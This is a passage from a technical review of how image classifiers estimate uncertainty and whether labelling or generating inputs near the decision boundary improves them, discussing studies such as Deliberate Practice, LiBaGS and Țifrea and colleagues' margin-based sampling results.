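Softmax was best at detecting ambiguous images, but the distance measure was better at detecting unfamiliar ones. Softmax also did better than chance on every kind of unfamiliar image, which partly supports Pearce and colleagues. However, softmax had an advantage on ambiguous images because the classifiers had been retrained on thousands of images like those in the test. The distance measure scored well below 0.5 on ambiguous images, so it usually rated them as more typical than ordinary ones.

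Mutual information does not quite match the theory. If the ambiguous digits were familiar to all 20 networks in the ensemble, every network should have scored each digit near one half, and the measure should have been near 0.5, but it was 0.84. Either the digits were still somewhat unfamiliar, or the measure also responds to ambiguity.

Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology*, ran a similar test on tissue images from lung cancer. They trained a GAN to produce image tiles that resembled adenocarcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, or something in between. A classifier's scores for 1,000 intermediate tiles were spread evenly between the two cancers, and they took this as confirmation that the tiles were intermediate. But if the spread was exactly even, only a fifth of the tiles scored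 between 0.4 and 0.6.

They then assembled intermediate tiles into artificial slides, gave each slide a random label, and added them to the training and validation data. Without artificial slides, the classifier correctly ranked 93.9% of pairs of slides with different labels. When half the slides were artificial, this fell to 81.1%.

Much of that fall may come from the random labels in the validation data. Half the slides are artificial, so about a quarter of the pairs consist of two artificial slides, which no classifier can rank better than chance. If the classifier still ranked 94% of the real pairs and 90% of the mixed pairs correctly, it would rank 81% of all pairs correctly, even though it was no worse at classifying real cancers.

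Dolezal and colleagues measured uncertainty with dropout. They ran each image through the network many times with a random subset of its units switched off, and took the standard deviation of the outputs. They set the cutoff for a confident prediction using training data alone. At most 0.8% of the artificial slides passed the cutoff, compared with 71% to 93% of the real ones, and the ranking score for confident predictions was between 94.5% and 96.6%.

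This impressive separation may not be due only to ambiguity. Every artificial slide in training was intermediate and had a random label, so the network could have learned to recognise traces of the GAN. Adding generated slides of clear adenocarcinoma and clear squamous carcinoma, with correct labels, would test this.

The same cutoff worked less well on slides of tumours that belonged to neither of the classifier's two classes. The classifier gave a confident label to 862 of these 4,015 slides, or 21.5%.

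### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

Part of the overlap between the two kinds of uncertainty comes from the sigmoid, which is steepest where its output is one half. If networks' logits vary by 0.5 either side of zero, their probabilities vary by 0.12 either side of one half. Around a logit of 4.6, the same variation changes the probabilities by only about 0.005. The same disagreement between logits therefore looks much larger when the output is near one half.

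Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found another limit in the formula. When a small ensemble is confident on average, the epistemic part cannot exceed the aleatoric part, whatever the individual outputs are. If two models average 0.95, their outputs are furthest apart at 0.9 and 1, because neither can exceed 1. Even then, 0.23 of the 0.29 bits of entropy count as aleatoric. With twenty models, nineteen can output 1 while one outputs 0, and all 0.29 bits count as epistemic. Christensen and colleagues conclude that larger ensembles reduce the problem.

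Young's objection is more fundamental because it concerns the definition. Suppose there are two kinds of input, A and B. Labels for A are fair coin flips. Every B input has the same label, but nobody knows which, and all the training data come from A. The best prediction is 0.5 for both. The uncertainty for A is aleatoric, but for B the mutual information is one bit, so by the formula all the uncertainty is epistemic.

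Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, and in practice they mean more data from the same source. A single example from B would resolve the uncertainty about B, but a million more from A would not reduce it. The formula and the definition therefore classify the same uncertainty differently. Allowing data from any source removes the contradiction, but then it matters which data one can get. If one in a thousand new examples comes from B, finding one takes around a thousand examples. Young proposes distinguishing three kinds of uncertainty: aleatoric, reducible with more of the same data, and reducible only with data from elsewhere.

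Young also proves that disagreement between networks can depend more on how they were trained than on epistemic uncertainty. In one setting, consistent training makes all the networks agree, although the true epistemic uncertainty stays above zero. In another, where the networks fit their training data exactly, doubling the size of the random starting weights quadruples the variance of their predictions without changing the information in the data. The second setting is closer to how people usually train ensembles.

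Experiments give mixed results on whether methods can separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that the two estimates are often coupled in practice, and cites findings that epistemic estimates can vanish as networks grow. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) tests methods on a two-class dataset with a square removed from the middle. Ensembles roughly separated the area where the classes overlap from the areas with little data, but another method classified the uncertainty in the empty square as aleatoric.

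*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a more successful separation of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic estimate was related to the model's errors, while the aleatoric estimate was almost the same for right and wrong predictions. The aleatoric estimate followed human disagreement, but only on datasets that recorded it. A model seems to need labels that show ambiguity to learn to recognise it, as Wei and colleagues also found when they trained a digit classifier on people's varied answers.

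The disputes are hard to settle partly because researchers test different things. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, note that no definition of the two kinds of uncertainty is universally accepted, and offer 13 partly artificial datasets whose true label probabilities are known. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared fourteen methods on images with repeated human labels. The methods that did well at detecting unfamiliar images or choosing examples for labelling did not necessarily best estimate how much of the error on a given image a better model could remove. For an input scored 0.5, this removable error is the quantity that matters, because it depends on how far 0.5 is from the true label probability.

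### What to search for instead

Someone looking for gaps in a classifier's knowledge can keep the same generator and search method but change the target.

| Target | What it favours | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One model's score near 0.5 | inputs on that model's boundary | all its confident mistakes |
| An ensemble's average near 0.5 | toss-ups and even splits between models | mistakes that most of the models share |
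| High mutual information | confident models that contradict each other | toss-ups, and mistakes that all the models share |
| Large distance from the training data | unfamiliar inputs, including noise | familiar inputs that the model gets wrong |
| Two models confident in different classes | inputs that at least one model gets wrong | mistakes that both models share |

Variance is a simpler measure of disagreement than mutual information. For ten models with two classes, both are largest when five models output 0 and five output 1. The ensemble's average is then exactly one half, so a search for averages near one half could find that input, but the search would rank it no higher than an input for which all ten models output 0.5.

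Distance from the training data is a poor target for an unrestricted search, because random noise would satisfy it. It also conflicts with using a generative model, whose purpose is to keep inputs typical. Distance is more useful as a check after the search. If an image scored near one half is close to many training examples, it is more likely to be ambiguous, whereas one far from all of them is more likely to reveal a gap in the training data.

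*JUCAL* adjusts the ensemble first so that the near-half search can still be used. It applies one temperature to all the models, then stretches or shrinks the differences between their logits, with both settings chosen on labelled data. Suppose two models have logits of 1 and 3, so their average probability is 0.84. Tripling their distance from the mean gives logits of −1 and 5, and the average falls to 0.63. If both logits had been 2, nothing would have changed. Where the models disagree too little, stretching their differences moves disputed inputs towards one half and leaves the others unchanged. In tests on text classification, five models adjusted this way could give better probabilities than fifty with a single temperature.

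Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched directly for images on which two models confidently differ. For models A and B and classes $a$ and $b$, they maximised

$$\min\{p_A(a),\; 1-p_A(b),\; p_B(b),\; 1-p_B(a)\}$$

The score is high only if model A detects class $a$ and not $b$, while model B detects $b$ and not $a$. Golan and colleagues gave each class its own sigmoid instead of using softmax, so a model could detect two digits in an image or none. If both models give both classes 0.5, the score is 0.5, below the 0.75 they required.

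With this target, nobody has to know the right answer during the search. If one model classifies an image as a 7 and the other classifies it as a 3, at least one is wrong. If the image is ambiguous, both models are overconfident.

Golan and colleagues compared nine digit classifiers. Starting from random noise, they generated images for every pair of models and every pair of digits, and selected 720 of them. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in each of these images and in 100 ordinary test images. When both models had learned only to tell the digits apart, the images were often meaningless to people, even for a network that had also trained on pictures without digits. When one of the models had learned what each digit looks like, the image almost always showed a recognisable digit, which was the one this model had assigned to the image. One such model, with a separate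 VAE for each digit, predicted people's ratings best, though no model explained them fully.

The method therefore showed which classifier was closer to human judgment, which images scored near one half by a single classifier could not do. But it depends on the choice of models. Two networks with the same blind spot agree on the images that exploit it, as happened with some of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images, so searching for disagreement between those networks would not find them.

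## Whether labelling or training on near-half inputs improves the classifier

A label for an input that scores near one half can be valuable because it shows which side of the boundary the input belongs on, even though the score is a poor measure of what the classifier does not know. Developers can pay someone to label near-half inputs, or generate inputs with labels already attached and add them to the training data. Either approach can do worse than picking inputs at random.

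### What a well-placed question can save

The earlier example of an unknown threshold between 0 and 1 shows how many labels near-half inputs can save. Each question asks for the label of the midpoint of the remaining interval, where a learner with no other information would give both classes a probability of 0.5. After $k$ questions, the interval has length $2^{-k}$, so ten questions narrow it to about 0.001. With $n$ random labelled numbers, the gap that contains the threshold has an average length of about $2/n$, so the same precision takes about 2,000 labels. Narrowing the interval to one millionth takes 20 questions or about two million random labels.

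Wang and Dughmi ask which other problems allow a saving like this. For an error of $\epsilon$, the number of labels grows as follows.

| What the learner has to find | Random labels | Questions from a pool | Constructed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold on a line | $1/\epsilon$ | $\log(1/\epsilon)$ | $\log(1/\epsilon)$ |
| A straight boundary in a plane | $1/\epsilon$ | $1/\epsilon$ | $\log(1/\epsilon)$ |
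| An interval on a line | $1/\epsilon$ | $1/\epsilon$ | $1/\epsilon$ |

The interval is hard to learn because it can be narrow and lie anywhere. If it is 0.001 wide, a learner may need about a thousand questions before it gets its first "yes". After that, bisecting towards each end takes only about ten more, so most of the questions go to finding the interval. A search for near-half inputs that starts from known examples of both classes traces the boundary between them, so it can easily miss a small region that nobody has found yet.

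Wang and Dughmi also construct a family of classifiers, each based on a continuous function with four linear pieces, for which constructed questions cannot achieve the logarithmic rate. Someone who already knew the right classifier could identify it to others with two labelled points, but a learner has to search for it. They conjecture that the logarithmic rate is possible only if a fixed number of questions can always rule out about half of the remaining classifiers. They prove this only for learners that need almost as few questions as possible.

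All these results require correct labels and a rough estimate of where real inputs lie. Without that estimate, the real inputs could all fall in regions where the learner requested no labels.

### Noisy answers and a misplaced boundary

Correct labels are hardest to get at the true boundary. If 90% of the cases that look like a given input belong to one class, a majority of three independent labels picks that class 97% of the time. If the split is 55 to 45, it takes about 270 labels for the majority to pick the more common class 95% of the time. This is the statistical side of the trouble Lang and Baum had with their human labellers.

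A mistake near the true boundary also matters less. Choosing the wrong class for the 55–45 input raises its error rate from 45% to 55%, but doing so for the 90–10 input raises it from 10% to 90%. Labelling near-half inputs therefore helps most while the classifier's boundary is still in the wrong place, because those inputs are then easy to label and the classifier gets many of them wrong.

Another problem, often called the cold start, is that a classifier trained on only a handful of labels may put its boundary far from the right place. In Settles's toy example, with two round clouds of points, labelling points near a misplaced line would tend to correct it. But if a classifier is confidently wrong about a whole cluster of inputs, selecting inputs that score near one half never picks any from that cluster.

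### Fewer labels than features

Training on near-half inputs can also fail without noise or a cold start. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022) proved in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* that logistic regression can learn less from inputs near the boundary than from random ones when there are far fewer labels than features, even if every label is correct and the selection uses the true boundary.

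In their setting, one feature determines the label and the other $d-1$ are random noise. With so few labels, many linear classifiers fit the labelled inputs perfectly, and training tends towards the one with the widest margin. This classifier separates the inputs partly by the relevant feature and partly by whatever noise happens to distinguish them. An input near the boundary has only a small value of the relevant feature, so the classifier has to rely more on the noise. If all $n$ labelled inputs lie at a distance $s$ from the true boundary, the combined weight of the noise features, relative to the weight of the relevant one, is roughly

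$$\frac{\sqrt{(d-1)/n}}{s}$$

The error bounds from Țifrea and colleagues contain a similar ratio. Suppose there are 100 labels and 1,000 noise features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the test inputs lie at a distance of 2. If the labelled inputs also lie at a distance of 2, the ratio is 1.6 and the classifier gets about 10% of the test inputs wrong. If they lie at a distance of 0.2, the ratio is 16 and it gets about 45% wrong, hardly better than guessing.

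Țifrea and colleagues then ran tests on 15 real tabular datasets, each with more than 100 features. To keep the labels clean, they removed training inputs that a linear classifier fitted to all the data misclassified. Each run began with labels for six randomly chosen inputs and added more, up to a quarter of the number of features. On most datasets, random selection was more likely to do better than near-boundary selection across a broad range of label counts. Near-boundary selection caught up as labels were added, although on one dataset this took more labels than a quarter of the number of features. Selecting inputs near the true boundary did consistently worse than selecting inputs near the classifier's own boundary.

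The obvious remedies did not help much. Mixing random picks with near-boundary ones still did worse than purely random selection over much of the range. Removing the quarter or half of the pool closest to the true boundary helped, but in practice nobody knows where that boundary is. Skipping the inputs closest to the classifier's current boundary did not help, because they are often not the ones closest to the true boundary.

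This does not contradict the logarithmic rate for straight boundaries. In $d$ dimensions, fixing a flat surface takes $d$ boundary points, as in Baum and Lang's method, and the failures occur before the learner has that many labels. The number of features also depends on how the input is represented. Huijser and van Gemert's linear classifier worked on a GAN's latent codes, and with error-free labels, choosing the most uncertain images beat random choice by one to two percentage points. Țifrea and colleagues found that near-boundary selection performed poorly for deep networks on several image tasks, but their proof does not cover those cases.

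### Expert labels when most labels are noisy

Hospitals often have many cheap labels and a few reliable ones. In *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026) use the reliable labels to decide which other cases an expert should see.

Let $\rho_+$ be the share of positive cases with a wrong label and $\rho_-$ the share of negative cases with one. If $\eta$ is the true probability that an input is positive, a model trained on the noisy labels learns

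$$\eta_\rho = (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,\eta + \rho_-$$

With $\rho_+ = 0.3$ and $\rho_- = 0.1$, a true probability of one half appears as a score of 0.4, and a score of 0.5 means a true probability of 0.67. Searching for inputs that score near 0.5 would therefore send the expert the wrong cases. Zhu and colleagues estimate the two error rates from the reliable labels and centre a band on the corrected threshold. The corrected model labels cases outside the band. For cases inside it, they either use an expert's label or draw a new label at random from the estimated true probability on each pass through the data.

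They tested this on simulated data and on 26,684 chest X-rays. For the X-rays, the noisy labels came from automatic text analysis and the reliable ones from radiologists. The simulation below has 100 features and wrong labels for 35% of positive and 15% of negative cases. The simulation column shows how much the error exceeds that of the best possible classifier. The F1 score is high only if the classifier finds most pneumonia cases and raises few false alarms.

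| Labels used for training | Simulation: extra error | X-rays: F1 | X-rays: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels only | 26.1% | 0.373 | 86.3% |
| Small reliable set only | 21.1% | 0.504 | 81.5% |
| Corrected, random labels in the band | 10.1% | 0.565 | 86.0% |
| Corrected, experts label 10% of cases | 6.5% | 0.568 | 86.2% |
| Corrected, experts label the whole band | 0.6% | 0.572 | 86.7% |
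| Reliable labels for everything | 0.5% | 0.574 | 87.0% |

Expert labels for the band remove almost all the remaining error in the simulation but add very little on the X-rays. There, the 10% version uses about 1,870 expert labels, and its F1 score is only 0.003 higher than with the version that needs none.

The model trained on noisy labels already ranked the X-rays about as well as the corrected models did (last column), so its main fault was probably its threshold. About 34% of the pneumonia-like cases lacked the label and 6% of the others had it, which moves the corrected threshold from 0.5 to about 0.36. Making this correction requires only the two error rates, not a label for every case near the boundary.

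The theory also assumes that experts make no mistakes, which is least likely to be true for cases in the band. Zhu and colleagues do not include sending the experts a random 10% of cases in their comparison, so the result does not show how much the choice of cases contributes.

### Generating harder images during training

Generated images can come already labelled. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* gives a text-to-image diffusion model the name of a class and uses that name as the label. The classifier trains only on these generated images until its accuracy on a real validation set stops improving. The method, called Deliberate Practice, then generates a new batch, using the entropy guidance described earlier to favour images on which the current classifier is uncertain. Training continues on the old and new images together.

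The baseline generates all its images in advance, without guidance. With 100 ImageNet classes, Deliberate Practice matched the baseline's best accuracy with 400,000 images instead of 3 million. With all 1,000 classes, it did better with 640,000 images than the baseline did with 13 million. In longer runs, its accuracy on 1,000 classes reached only 55.1%, compared with 82.6% for a network trained on 1.3 million real images. But the classifier trained on generated images did better on sketches and other artistic versions of the objects.

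Selecting more uncertain images improved accuracy only up to a point. In one experiment, the researchers trained on 130,000 ordinary generated images and then added 130,000 high-entropy images selected from pools of up to 2.4 million. Accuracy rose with the size of the pool and then fell, probably because the most extreme selections contained harmful outliers. Accuracy also rose and then fell as guidance became stronger. Guidance took 1.82 times as long per image as ordinary generation, but needed about a fifth as much computation as generating a large pool and discarding most of it.

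The difficult images also changed during training. For "school bus", the guided generator at first produced buses with unusual colours, and later ones with unusual shapes and viewpoints. Images that the classifier misclassified when they were added to the training set had often been easier for it earlier in training. A set of near-half inputs can therefore go out of date as the classifier changes.

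The theory behind the method, like Țifrea and colleagues' theory, uses a linear classifier with correct labels. It predicts that selecting examples near the boundary saves data up to a point. The results probably differ largely because of the amount of data. Deliberate Practice starts selecting only after the classifier has learned what it can from a large ordinary training set, while the failures on tabular data occurred with very few labels.

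### LiBaGS

Moturu, Goldenberg and Taati (2026), in *LiBaGS*, select from a pool of generated candidates instead of steering the generator. A model trained on the real data gives each candidate its class probabilities, with a gap $\Delta$ between the top two and an entropy $H$. The candidate's importance is

$$r = e^{-\Delta^2/2\tau^2}\, H\, b$$

where $\tau$ sets how wide a band counts as near the boundary. The factor $b$, between 0 and 1, is the support filter. It is high if the candidate resembles real data, so noise that happens to score one half gets a low value. The candidate's score is then

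$$\left[\sqrt{r/\lambda} - n\hat{p}\right]_+$$

where $n\hat{p}$ estimates how much real data lies nearby, $\lambda$ controls the total number of selections, and the plus sign means that negative values become zero. By the square root, a region four times as important should have twice as much data, and the score subtracts what is already there. LiBaGS also avoids near-duplicates and stops when another image would add too little.

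Each selected image gets a soft label, meaning a probability for each class instead of a single answer:

$$\tilde{y} = (1-a)\,e_c + a\,\pi, \qquad a = e^{-\Delta^2/2\tau^2}$$

Here $e_c$ gives all the probability to the class the generator was asked for, and $\pi$ is the model's prediction. Suppose the generator was asked for a dog, the model gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and $\tau$ is 0.2. Then $a$ is 0.61 and the label for "dog" is 0.64.

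This avoids giving an ambiguous image a confident label, but it has a drawback that is greatest at the boundary. At an exact tie, $a$ is 1 and the label is the model's own 0.5. That label is right if the image is ambiguous, but if the boundary is in the wrong place, the label trains the new classifier to keep it there.

Moturu and colleagues tested LiBaGS on three small tasks: two interlocking crescents of points with real data missing near the boundary, handwritten 3s and 8s, and CIFAR-10 cats and dogs with 25 real images per class. Every selection method added the same number of examples. The figures are accuracies averaged over five runs.

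| Added to the real data | Crescents | 3s and 8s | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.6% | 93.9% | 80.4% |
| Random candidates | 93.0% | 94.9% | 81.2% |
| Most uncertain candidates | 94.3% | 93.9% | 80.8% |
| LiBaGS selection | 94.5% | 95.4% | 81.6% |

LiBaGS has the highest average on all three, and Moturu and colleagues attribute this to filling realistic gaps near the boundary. But randomly selected candidates provide between two thirds and three quarters of the gain. On the digits and photographs, LiBaGS leads random selection by 0.5 and 0.4 percentage points, while the standard deviations of its accuracy across runs are 3.2 and 1.7 points. Five runs are too few to establish such small differences. The gain is clearest on the crescents, but there Moturu and colleagues had removed the real data near the boundary and used a simulator to supply the missing points.

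Selecting only by uncertainty did worse than random selection on both image tasks. This fits the idea that near-half images need a realism check, but the tests did not remove the support filter and the soft labels separately, so they do not show which part of LiBaGS matters.

### The camouflaged animals

Dobhal and Singh (2026), in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, report a careful test in which targeting uncertain groups of images did not help. They trained networks to outline camouflaged animals in photographs, using 4,447 labelled synthetic images to which another 1,000 generated images could be added. To allocate the additional images, they divided 4,040 unlabelled real photographs into 75 clusters and measured how much a network's outputs differed from those of a running average of its earlier versions. Clusters with larger differences received more of the 1,000 images. This differs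 from targeting individual outputs near one half, but the reasoning is the same.

The baseline added 1,000 random images from the same generator. Dobhal and Singh scored the outlines from 0 to 1 and counted a difference as real only if it exceeded twice the spread between training runs and had the same sign in every run.

| Comparison | Difference in score | Needed to count |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted against random, eight runs each | +0.0024 | 0.0069 |
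| Targeted by the clusters' true errors against random | +0.0008 | 0.0061 |
| Targeted against random, with more training steps | +0.0014 | 0.0116 |
| Targeted against a method expected to be worse | +0.0197 | 0.0060 |

The last row shows that the experiment could detect an effect of about 0.02, but it could have missed a much smaller benefit from targeting. The second row is the most informative because even perfect knowledge of where the network made errors did not help.

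Dobhal and Singh also tested whether any gain from targeting comes from which clusters it favours or from how strongly it concentrates on a few, two effects that most comparisons with random selection don't separate. They kept the concentration the same and shuffled or reversed the uncertainty scores. For one of the two networks, targeting the most uncertain clusters improved the accuracy of the animals' edges, but concentrating on the least uncertain clusters improved it almost as much.

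The paper attributes the failure to several causes. The photographs did not form clear clusters, and only about a fifth of the variation in error lay between clusters, so no choice of clusters could address the rest. The uncertainty score followed errors in individual pixels about twice as closely as errors in the overall shape, which the main score measured. The generator also only painted new backgrounds around animals already in the training set, so the method was choosing among images of the same animals.

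This last cause is probably the most important difference from Deliberate Practice, whose generator was trained on a large outside collection and could supply new shapes and viewpoints. In the LiBaGS tests, the pool for 3s and 8s even included difficult real digits from outside the training set. Deliberate Practice also targeted individual images and updated its target as the classifier changed, whereas the camouflage images came from a pool generated once in advance.

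Another difference is how much the classifier could still improve. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) studies generators trained only on the classifier's training images. Synthetic images helped most when they were hard to distinguish from real ones and the classifier had room to improve. Otherwise they helped little or did harm. Ordinary augmentation, which alters existing images, achieved most of the largest gains with the same number of training steps.

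### When near-half data has helped

Labelling near-half inputs helps most clearly when the labels are reliable and the learner has enough of them for the number of features. Both conditions held in Baum and Lang's tests with a computer labeller and in Huijser and van Gemert's tests with error-free labels. When there are fewer labels than features, random selection is safer. If many of the existing labels are wrong, it makes sense to estimate the error rates and move the threshold before paying experts to label cases near it.

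The best-supported way to use generated training data is to add moderately difficult images, made by a generator that has learned more than the classifier, after the classifier has stopped improving on ordinary images. The labels have to come from a source other than the classifier, such as the prompt, because the classifier's own labels cannot correct its boundary. The evidence for Deliberate Practice is strongest for classifiers trained without any real images, so the savings may be much smaller for someone who already has many real images.

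To test whether near-half inputs help, a developer can train one classifier on them and another on the same number of random inputs, for the same number of steps, and repeat both runs with several random seeds. For generated images, the developer can also run a control in which the generator is guided by an unrelated classifier's uncertainty. If those images help just as much, the near-half images help because they are unusual rather than because they lie near this classifier's boundary.
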